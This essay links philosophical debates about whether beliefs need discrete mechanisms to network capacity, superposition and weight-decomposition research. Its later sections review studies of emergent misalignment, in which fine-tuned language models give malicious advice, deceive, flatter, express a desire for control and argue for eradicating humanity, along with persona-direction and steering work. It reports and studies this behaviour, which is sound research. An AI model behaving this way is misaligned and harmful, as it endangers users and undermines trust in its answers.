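In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich separates this last issue from the rest of propositional modularity. He calls it the *principle of individual efficacy*: it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role on a given occasion, and the question typically has a definite answer. Clark accepts the principle but denies that it requires a distinct state for each belief. Under the counterfactual test he proposes instead, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but she would still have called without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause.

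Stich objects that the test fails when a person has a second reason that could have led to the same result. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. Suppose his belief about the train leads him to conclude that the butler is lying, and he doesn't think about the hotel. Without that belief, he might have thought about the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. The test fails in the same way for Alice if she would have gone to the office anyway to send her e-mail.

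Clark could describe the outcome more precisely. Without the belief about the train, Clouseau might have reached his conclusion a minute later, or mentioned the hotel when he accused the butler. Alice might have gone to her own desk instead of her assistant's. The added precision helps in many ordinary cases, but not when the spare reason would have produced exactly the same behaviour at the same time.

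Networks pose another difficulty for the test. To find out whether Network A's information about "Dogs have legs" contributes to its correct answer for "Cats have legs", we have to ask what it would have answered without that information. We could train a new network on the other fifteen propositions, or we could adjust Network A's weights so that it gets "Dogs have legs" wrong. Many adjustments would do this, and some would probably change the answer about cats while others would not. Each adjustment gives a clear result, but nothing in the network determines which one corresponds to simply lacking the information. Goodman's conditionals about Caesar have a similar problem. A researcher who edits a fact in a language model also has to choose among many possible edits, which may affect the model's other answers differently.

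In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel challenge an assumption they attribute to Ramsey and colleagues, that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. They offer a concrete network as a counterexample. Defenders of Ramsey and colleagues' argument reply that no feature of this network is really both causally discrete and distributed.

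Network A illustrates both sides of the disagreement. When the question is about dogs, input units 3 to 6 are off, so the sixteen weights from those units contribute nothing. Some of what the network stores about fish and cats is therefore idle, and it makes sense to ask which weights play a role. But the idle weights serve whole groups of propositions, five about fish and five about cats. The network also stores information about fish in the weights from units 1 and 2, which are active for every question. So we can say that some information about fish is idle, but not that "Fish have gills" is idle and "Fish have fins" is not.

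In a larger network, different inputs can activate different hidden units, so two pieces of information might affect an answer through different intermediate activations even if the same weights store both. The example of the person who works out 17 × 6 shows how this could happen. If Clouseau's brain were such a network, a pattern for the closed hotel might appear while he thought about the butler on Monday but not on Tuesday. That would meet the requirement illustrated by Alice's case without a separate place for each belief in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues are right that Network A has no such patterns, since each input passes through it once and produces a single pattern, but their argument does not show that every network with superpositional storage has this limitation.

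Gerard O'Brien argued instead that common sense can accept *causal holism*, the view that all of a network's stored information acts together. This view fits the background knowledge behind an inference. Clouseau would probably not have drawn his conclusion without knowing what hotels and trains are, and we do not usually ask which piece of this knowledge was active. Causal holism is harder to apply to Alice. If she says she came to see her assistant and the e-mail played no part, causal holism seems to make her wrong, or at least to require a different interpretation of what she said.

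### From a false theory to no beliefs

Stich came to doubt the fourth premise of his argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he grants for the sake of argument that common sense is seriously wrong about beliefs, and asks why it should follow that there are none. The answer depends on how words refer to things. On a simple *description theory*, the word "belief" refers to whatever fits nearly everything that common sense says about beliefs, and to nothing if nothing fits. But every theory probably contains some mistakes, so if small mistakes were enough to make a theory's terms refer to nothing, hardly anything we now believe in would exist.

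On a *causal-historical theory*, a word refers to whatever people originally applied it to, even if they described it badly. William Lycan accepts such a theory and expects "belief" to turn out to refer to an information-bearing inner state that has only a few of the features common sense gives it. Ramsey and colleagues objected that, by this standard, phlogiston might exist too, because it could turn out to be oxygen. They wanted a theory of reference somewhere between the two.

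Stich later gave up looking for one. He suspects that our intuitions about reference do not determine whether a word from a badly mistaken theory refers to anything. If so, "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false in just the situation where eliminativists want to assert it. Even if it were true or false, he thinks that would be uninteresting, because it would depend on one rather arbitrary way, among many, of connecting words to the world. He also doubts that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and for the reasons he refers readers to the reply he wrote with Warfield to Clark and Smolensky.

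Without the fourth premise, the argument could still show that common sense is wrong about how people store and use what they know. A psychologist who accepted Network A as a model of memory might still say that Alice believes her assistant is at the office, just as astronomers still talked about planets after Copernicus. But the psychologist would have to stop assuming that a separate part of Alice's brain stores that belief. She would also need a new way to explain the difference between going to the office to see an assistant and going there to send e-mail, or give up the idea that there is always a difference.

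## A layer of neurons: how many tendencies shared parts can hold

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that answered sixteen questions correctly with 73 shared numbers, but this result doesn't show how much more those numbers could have held. We can treat each pairing of an input with an output as a small disposition, such as the disposition to give a high output for "Fish have gills". We can then ask how many pairings one set of weights can carry if each output could have been either high or low, a question that has an exact answer for a single neuron.

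### One neuron with three weights

A *threshold unit* is a neuron that outputs + if its weighted sum is positive and − if it is negative. Suppose one has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and receives three inputs, A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 1) and C = (0, 1, 1). The sums are w₁ + w₂ for A, w₁ + w₃ for B and w₂ + w₃ for C, so every weight contributes to two of them and no input-output pairing has a weight of its own.

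We can still choose the three outputs in any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible ways. For example, weights of 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5 give sums of 1, 1 and −1. Setting all three weights to 0.5 gives sums of 1, 1 and 1, which changes only the output for C. Raising only w₂, from −0.5 to 1, would change the outputs in the same way, because the sum for A would rise to 2.5 but stay positive. The three dispositions are therefore separable, although they share all their weights.

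A fourth input, D = (1, 1, 1), has the sum w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is half the total of the other three sums. If A, B and C all produce the same output, D must produce it too, so the neuron can produce only 14 of the 16 output patterns. When all four outputs are +, no change to the weights can reverse only D's output, so here sharing does make a disposition inseparable from others. Adding a bias, which acts as a fourth weight, would make all 16 patterns possible.

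### When the weights run out

In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) gives a formula for the number of patterns that a neuron with N weights can produce on P inputs:

> C(P, N) = 2 × Σ (k = 0 to N − 1) of (P − 1 choose k)

The term "P − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of P − 1. The formula assumes that the inputs are in *general position*, which means that no input in any group of N is a weighted sum of the others in that group. For a neuron with three weights, it gives these results:

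| Inputs | Possible patterns | Patterns the neuron can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 |

The proof adds one input at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. Each pattern the neuron can produce on the old inputs extends to the new input in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if some weights that produce it also give the new input a sum of exactly zero. Requiring a zero sum leaves N − 1 weights free to vary, so C(P, N − 1) of the old patterns extend in both ways. Hence C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1). With three weights, adding a fourth input gives 8 + 6 = 14 patterns.

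However many weights a neuron has, it can produce exactly half the possible patterns on twice that many inputs, so Cover puts its capacity at two inputs per weight. The limit is sharp when the neuron has many weights. With 1,000 weights, it can produce all but about one in a million of the patterns on 1,800 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 of the patterns on 2,200.

The neuron with three weights can hold only a limited number of independent pairings, but it still responds to infinitely many inputs, much as a pair of scales has a disposition for every weight someone could put in the pan. Fixing some of its responses can settle others. By the argument above, 12 of the 32 patterns on six inputs leave the response to a seventh open, and the other 20 settle it. Training can therefore give a neuron dispositions it was not directly trained to have. Cover cautioned that when outputs are assigned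 at random, it takes many training examples before the response to a new input is likely to be settled.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that inputs that are not in general position allow fewer patterns. If D were (2, 2, 0), it would always get the same output as A. This is a restriction if we want different outputs for A and D, but it helps if we want the same one, because getting A right then guarantees getting D right.

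Language models have a similar limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, where nothing learned about one string helps with another. The models memorised more of the data until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter (a weight or bias). One bit can store one yes-or-no answer, so on this estimate a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion unrelated answers, or 450 megabytes.

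The figure depends on the set-up. Similar experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits from synthetic facts. But in the random-data experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model was full, it began to generalise and its unintended memorisation fell. Generalising can reduce how much a model has to store, since one that learns to add by columns doesn't have to store 10¹⁶ separate sums.

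### Five features on two neurons

Cover's theorem limits what weights can store. How much a layer's activations can register about a single input is a separate question. Researchers call the properties a network registers *features*, for example that a text is in French, and they often think of each feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations point in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If features had to be at right angles to each other, two neurons could hold only two.

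Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to pass five features through two neurons and then recover them. When all the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. The last two cases are examples of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

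Suppose the five features are French, recipes, music, dogs and arithmetic, in that order around the pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If the text is in French and has none of the other features, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The readings for the absent features are *interference*. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for French and zero for the others.

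This fails for a French text about music. The directions for French and music add up to a vector that points exactly towards recipes, and the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the subtraction, only the recipes reading remains, so the network misses both French and music and wrongly detects recipes.

Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, or rarely present. If each of the five features independently appears in 10% of texts, about 8% of texts have two or more. If each appears in 1%, about 0.1% do. Having more neurons also reduces interference. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically interfere at a strength of about 0.03, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

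In this toy network, each feature has its own output unit, so we could silence French and keep the other features by lowering that unit's bias. Removing only French from the two shared neurons is harder. If we erase the French direction from their activations, the other four features end up on a single line, where recipes and music point the same way and differ only in strength. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes the general point that modifying one feature disturbs others that share its dimensions. It distinguishes features that overlap only for lack of space from those that overlap because they are related.

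Overlap between related features can even be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to encode which words appear in passages of internet text. Words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions, so each word helped the network recover the other. The original experiments mostly didn't show this because their features were independent.

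The number of features a layer can hold also depends on what reads them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two sparse features on one neuron. A reader that can only multiply and add leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained. One that can also turn negative values into zero recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even if the next layer can only read them by multiplying and adding.

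However, we can't conclude that a layer supports exponentially many tendencies. A feature that a layer encodes counts as a tendency of the model only if it affects the output through later layers.

### Computing with shared neurons

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask how many new features a network can compute from those it has. Their main example is a list of "ands". One new feature might be present when a text is in French and about music, and another when it contains a question and a number.

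Their lower bound comes from counting. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and we want a network to compute 1,000 "ands", each for one of the 499,500 possible pairs. There are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 pairs. Each list needs its own setting of the weights, because the same weights always compute the same list. The weights must therefore hold about log₂(499,500¹⁰⁰⁰), or 18,900 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is about 2,370 weights. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so it would need at least 49 neurons.

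This is far fewer than one neuron per "and", but far more than the layer would need just to represent the results. In general, Adler and Shavit show that computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters, whereas representing them can take as few as log m neurons. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, or about 100,000 for 1,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors. The bound on parameters has the same form even if the network gets a limited share of inputs wrong.

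Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the bound. It assigns each "and" its own random set of neurons. If a text is in French, every neuron in the set for "French and music" receives 1, and if it is about music, each receives another 1. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero, so it is active only when both features are present. Each neuron belongs to many sets, which causes some stray activity. The network removes this by averaging over each set and setting small values to zero. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the usual way.

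It is unclear whether an "and" has a discrete mechanism in such a network. Each "and" has its own set of neurons, but it shares every neuron in that set with other "ands". Similarly, each piano chord has its own combination of keys, but if the string for middle C snaps, it affects every chord that contains middle C. I would not call the set a discrete mechanism for the purpose of removing one tendency, because removing the set would damage other tendencies.

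The calculation assumes that features are simply true or false and that only a few are present at once. The resources the construction needs grow exponentially with the number present. Trained networks also may not use this scheme. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks to compute many "ands" at once and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones theorists had constructed.

Researchers even disagree about whether a well-known toy network computes in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that it probably does not. In reply, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that the answer depends on how training measures errors. Networks trained on squared errors learned half of 100 features perfectly and none of the rest, while those trained on the fourth power of the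 errors learned all 100 about equally well, which required sharing neurons.

Raising errors to the fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, relative to small ones, than squaring does. Suppose a network can get one feature wrong by 1 or four features wrong by 0.5 each. The squares add up to 1 either way, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and only 0.25 in the second. Two networks with the same number of neurons can therefore differ in whether their features share neurons, depending on which errors training penalised most.

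*The Ball and the Box* (2026) concludes that having fewer neurons than features is consistent with several mechanisms, so counting dimensions cannot show that a layer computes in superposition. It also warns against relying on average error rates, because a layer that computes a million "ands" and gets one wrong on every input has an error rate of only one in a million.

The mathematics therefore shows that the same weights can support a great many tendencies, as long as there are enough parameters and we can tolerate some errors. But the bounds are the same for every list of 1,000 "ands", so we cannot use them to work out which list a given network computes.

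Looking inside the network does not immediately solve this problem either. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature may be easy to describe even if the network does not use it. They cite an experiment with *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for finding features. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

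### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for mechanisms in a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for splitting the weights into components that add up to the original, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical. The approach could find discrete mechanisms even where every weight is shared by more than one of them.

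A small example illustrates how. Suppose two neurons feed two others. The first receiving neuron multiplies the activations by 3 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 3. We can split these four weights into two pieces:

| | Weights of first receiving neuron | Weights of second receiving neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Piece 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Piece 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If the activations are 1 and 1, piece 1 contributes 4 to each receiving neuron and piece 2 contributes nothing. If they are 1 and −1, piece 1 contributes nothing and piece 2 contributes 2 and −2. Each input therefore has its own mechanism, which we could remove without affecting the response to the other input. Both mechanisms use all four weights, so a mechanism can be a share of every weight rather than a group of weights.

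However, the split depends on the inputs, so the four weights alone do not determine which mechanisms the network has. If the network only ever received the activations (1, 0) or (0, 1), it would make more sense to put the weights from the first neuron in one piece and those from the second in the other.

A given range of inputs may still have a best answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a result of this kind for features. If the inputs combine the features in enough different ways, any other equally efficient set of features must sometimes use at least twice as many to describe an input.

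In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Their method looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Any given input should need as few pieces as possible, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed about 205 on average for each token. For instance, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

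If this is right, the model is more like Evans's speaker who has a state for each word than the one who has a state for each sentence. The pieces are discrete, but a single response uses a couple of hundred of them, and most presumably contribute to many other responses. A tendency as broad as flattery would probably be a way of combining pieces that also contribute to other tendencies.

The number of pieces the method uses hardly depends on how many it is allowed, which is one reason to take the pieces seriously. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times its original value, the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly different count). Two rival methods found more features whenever they were allowed more.

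But the pieces do not fully account for the model's behaviour. When the researchers kept only those that their method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its training. Many pieces that seem unneeded one by one can also matter a great deal together. When the researchers searched for the combinations of such pieces whose removal would do the most damage, the difference from the original model's predictions (where zero means identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160.

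Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better decomposition would be more robust, but they do not think it should survive every such search, because the search can exploit random interference in idle parts of the network. That seems reasonable if the goal is a useful description, but less satisfying if it is to establish that the model has these mechanisms and no others. They say in a footnote that one would first have to accept, as a philosophical matter, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

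They also tried to change one tendency by editing a single piece, which was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon. They changed its weights by hand so that the model would tend to write "o" after the colon. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. For comparison, they trained a small addition to the same layer's weights on 947 examples, without specifying which piece to change. The trained addition had fewer side effects than the edit, both on the surrounding text and elsewhere.

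The researchers call their investigation very preliminary. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. Even in this favourable case, the method that ignored those parts separated the emoticon tendency from the others more cleanly.

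## A language model whose traits change together

Developers often teach a language model a new habit by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples. If a broad tendency such as flattery comes from many small mechanisms that also contribute to other tendencies, fine-tuning on one habit should sometimes change others that seem unrelated.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an extreme case when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The examples never mentioned the flaws or expressed any wish to do harm. Yet the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for eradicating humanity.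 The effect is known as *emergent misalignment*. A version of the 2025 paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites misalignment rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming.

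Fine-tuning of any kind might have damaged the model's good behaviour, so the experiment needs a control. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure and insecure code, and on good and bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then tested it on 44 questions. Only training on the bad answers caused broad misalignment. For instance, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

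Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers was enough to cause broad misalignment. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspect that training strengthens something the model already represents.

Other researchers have found the effect less dependable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had at least 235 billion parameters. Yet Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to cause emergent misalignment in many models,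 but not reliably in all of them.

### Features behind the change

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activations in terms of 2.1 million features, and selected 1,000 that had become more active on the test questions. They then *steered* the model with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model ran. Ten features had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

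The strongest feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a villainous character reduces the error on the new training examples because it makes insecure code more likely, but it also makes many other kinds of bad behavior more likely.

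On this explanation, writing bad code and giving bad life advice could be two manifestations of a single disposition to behave like a villain. Someone who believes that dispositions require discrete mechanisms might add that the toxic persona feature is the mechanism underlying this one.

The other nine features make this harder to accept. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature related to sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

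In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found directions shared by different misaligned open models that researchers could add or remove. Drake and Eberstadt tested how far such a direction is shared. They calculated a "persona direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. When they added a direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B to another version without the same fine-tuning, 2.83% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small but appeared on all eight test questions.

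They also removed the direction from a model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction is therefore one of the causes of the misalignment, but the model still gave misaligned answers nearly half as often without it. Removing the persona direction they had found with insecure code did not eliminate the misalignment either.

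Drake and Eberstadt compared four directions, one for insecure code and one each for bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They measured overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The raw cosine for finance and sports was 0.57. But a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Correcting for this lowered the cosine to 0.04. The highest corrected cosine among the six pairs was 0.27, for code and medicine, whereas directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines between 0.75 and 0.84. The four kinds of training apparently produce similar behaviour through partly different internal changes.

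### Narrow change without broad change

Drake and Eberstadt found that training can teach a model to write insecure code and give malicious advice, or only one of the two, depending on how many weights it can change. The two behaviors therefore don't have to change together.

Developers often use *low-rank* fine-tuning to save computing power. Suppose a layer connects 5,000 activations to 5,000 others, which takes 25 million weights. Rank-1 training learns one list of 5,000 numbers for the inputs and another for the outputs, and changes each weight by the product of its input's number and its output's number. This way, 10,000 numbers determine all 25 million changes. Higher ranks add more pairs of lists and can make more specific changes.

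Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Misalignment fell steadily as the rank rose, while insecure code became more common, though less steadily. When training could change all the weights freely, one model wrote insecure code 9.9% of the time and gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time. At least in this model, then, a habit of writing insecure code can occur without broad misalignment.

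Their explanation is that training that can adjust only a few numbers cannot build a mechanism just for insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona, which helps a little with the task. Training that can adjust more numbers can build something more specialised. However, two smaller models from the same family showed little misalignment at any rank. And when Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time even though training could change every weight. Training that can change more weights can therefore separate the two habits, but it will not necessarily do so.

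According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment reduces the training error more than a narrow change does. If so, the traits may change together because the broad change reduces the error more, even when the network could make a narrow one. Researchers can also steer training away from the broad change. Helena Casademunt and colleagues cut the misalignment caused by training on insecure code roughly tenfold by removing selected directions from the activations during fine-tuning.

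Retraining can also separate the two habits. Wang and colleagues used insecure code to make a GPT-4o model misaligned, then fine-tuned it on good answers. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment. Good health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the bad coding habit had partly outlasted the misalignment.

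The speed of this recovery may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples also seemed to remove misalignment at once, but mainly because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. It is unclear whether answer length affected the earlier result.

### How evenly the traits move

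A single rate of misaligned answers could hide traits that change separately. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

> Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became bad. Some of the average results were:

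| Model | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content | Hostility to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Twelve of the datasets had a control with good answers, usually to the same prompts. Across all eight behaviours, the average change was 0.23 after training on the bad answers and −0.02 after training on the good ones.

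Ministral's traits changed together, but in Gemma-4-31B deception rose while most other traits hardly changed. The original Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers on about 70% of the relevant items, so the deception score of 0.43 represents a rise of only about 12 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B changed little, possibly because the training method could adjust the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

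Domingues and colleagues summarised the pattern with a measure of *effective dimensionality*. They first found the combination of behaviours that accounted for as much of the variation as possible, then the combination that accounted for most of what was left, and so on. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation that these combinations explain, the effective dimensionality is

> 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

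The value would be 8 if the eight behaviours varied independently and equally, each with a 1/8 share of the variation, and 1 if they always moved together. The result was 1.63, because a single combination of the behaviours explained 77.5% of the variation. Most of the rest came from deception and from answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

This is weaker evidence for a common cause of most of the traits than it appears, because the calculation mainly compares models. Before combining the results, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average, which left mostly the difference between models that changed a lot and models that changed little. Fine-tuning may have a stronger effect on Ministral than on Gemma-4-31B. Ministral could then score higher on nearly every behaviour even if each had its own mechanism, just as a pupil who studies more may improve in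 both French and chemistry.

The apparent independence of deception and weapons is also uncertain. The grading models agreed least with a human grader on these two behaviours, although that comparison used only about 22 answers per behaviour. Grading errors could make a trait seem to vary separately when it does not.

Averaged over all models and datasets, sycophancy rose by 0.25 on political items, but by only 0.005 on items that tested whether a model would abandon its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" The second estimate is imprecise, but the gap is large. Endorsing a user's politics and giving in to a user's doubts may therefore be separable, even if both count as sycophancy, and someone who measured only one could easily be wrong about the other.

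### Directions for named traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations for traits a researcher can name in advance. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the method on 53 traits in two open models. To find a direction for sycophancy, for example, they instructed a model to be sycophantic in one set of answers and to avoid sycophancy in another. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added this vector to the activations at increasing strengths, while another model graded how strongly each answer expressed the trait.

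A trait counted as *steerable* if the model scored below 70 out of 100 for it without steering and steering added at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 of the 53 traits were steerable, including sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration. Another 24 were *natural*, meaning that the model already scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. The remaining trait was *intractable*, meaning that steering did not work. In the other model, gpt-oss-20b, only 18 traits were steerable, so whether a trait is steerable depends on the model as well as the trait.

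A natural trait might still have a direction of its own. If a model already scores 95 for being goal-oriented, steering can add at most five points. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so their test could not show whether subtracting one would weaken such a trait.

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits to find out how traits interfere. In some pairs of steerable traits, each trait scored more than 20 points lower than it had alone. This never happened when a pair included a natural trait. The interference does not necessarily mean that two traits share a mechanism, because they added both vectors at full strength, which may have pushed the activations so far from their usual range that later layers could not process them normally.

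Steering may have limited side effects even when directions overlap considerably. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, but steering a model to be more nervous changed its carelessness by 18% as much as its nervousness, which is probably less than a researcher would have expected from the angle between the vectors alone.

Activations can also help predict what fine-tuning will do. As Drake and Eberstadt report, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to screen training data before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active,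 although the misalignment score was still zero.

That early rise could mean that the model already had a tendency the test questions did not trigger. It could also mean that the tendency was still too weak to produce misaligned answers, or that the feature responded to some harmless effect of training. A feature can be a useful warning sign in all three cases. Telling them apart would require testing the model with more varied prompts.

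### One ability, several mechanisms

The main difficulty so far has been that one internal change can affect many traits. Conversely, several mechanisms can support one ability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that, because of such "parallel mechanisms", any understanding language models have differs radically from ours.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network that developed two mechanisms for one task. The task was to add numbers on a loop of 113, much as we add hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too.

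Beckmann and Queloz explain that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. If a full turn represents 113, then 55 is 55/113 of a turn and 71 is 71/113. Together they make one full turn and another 13/113, so the answer is 13. A full turn brings a rotation back to where it began, so the network did not need a separate step to subtract 113.

For part of its training, the network had both the memorised answers and the general method. A penalty on large weights then gradually removed the memorised answers. To measure how well each method worked by itself, Nanda and colleagues tested the network at various points in training, first disabling the parts that carried out the rotations and then disabling everything else.

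While both methods are available, the network's disposition to answer 13 may survive the loss of either one. A researcher who removes the memorised answer and sees no change might wrongly conclude that it contributed nothing. Similarly, when nearly half of the misaligned answers survived the removal of a persona direction, other mechanisms may have been producing those answers all along, or may have become important only after the removal.

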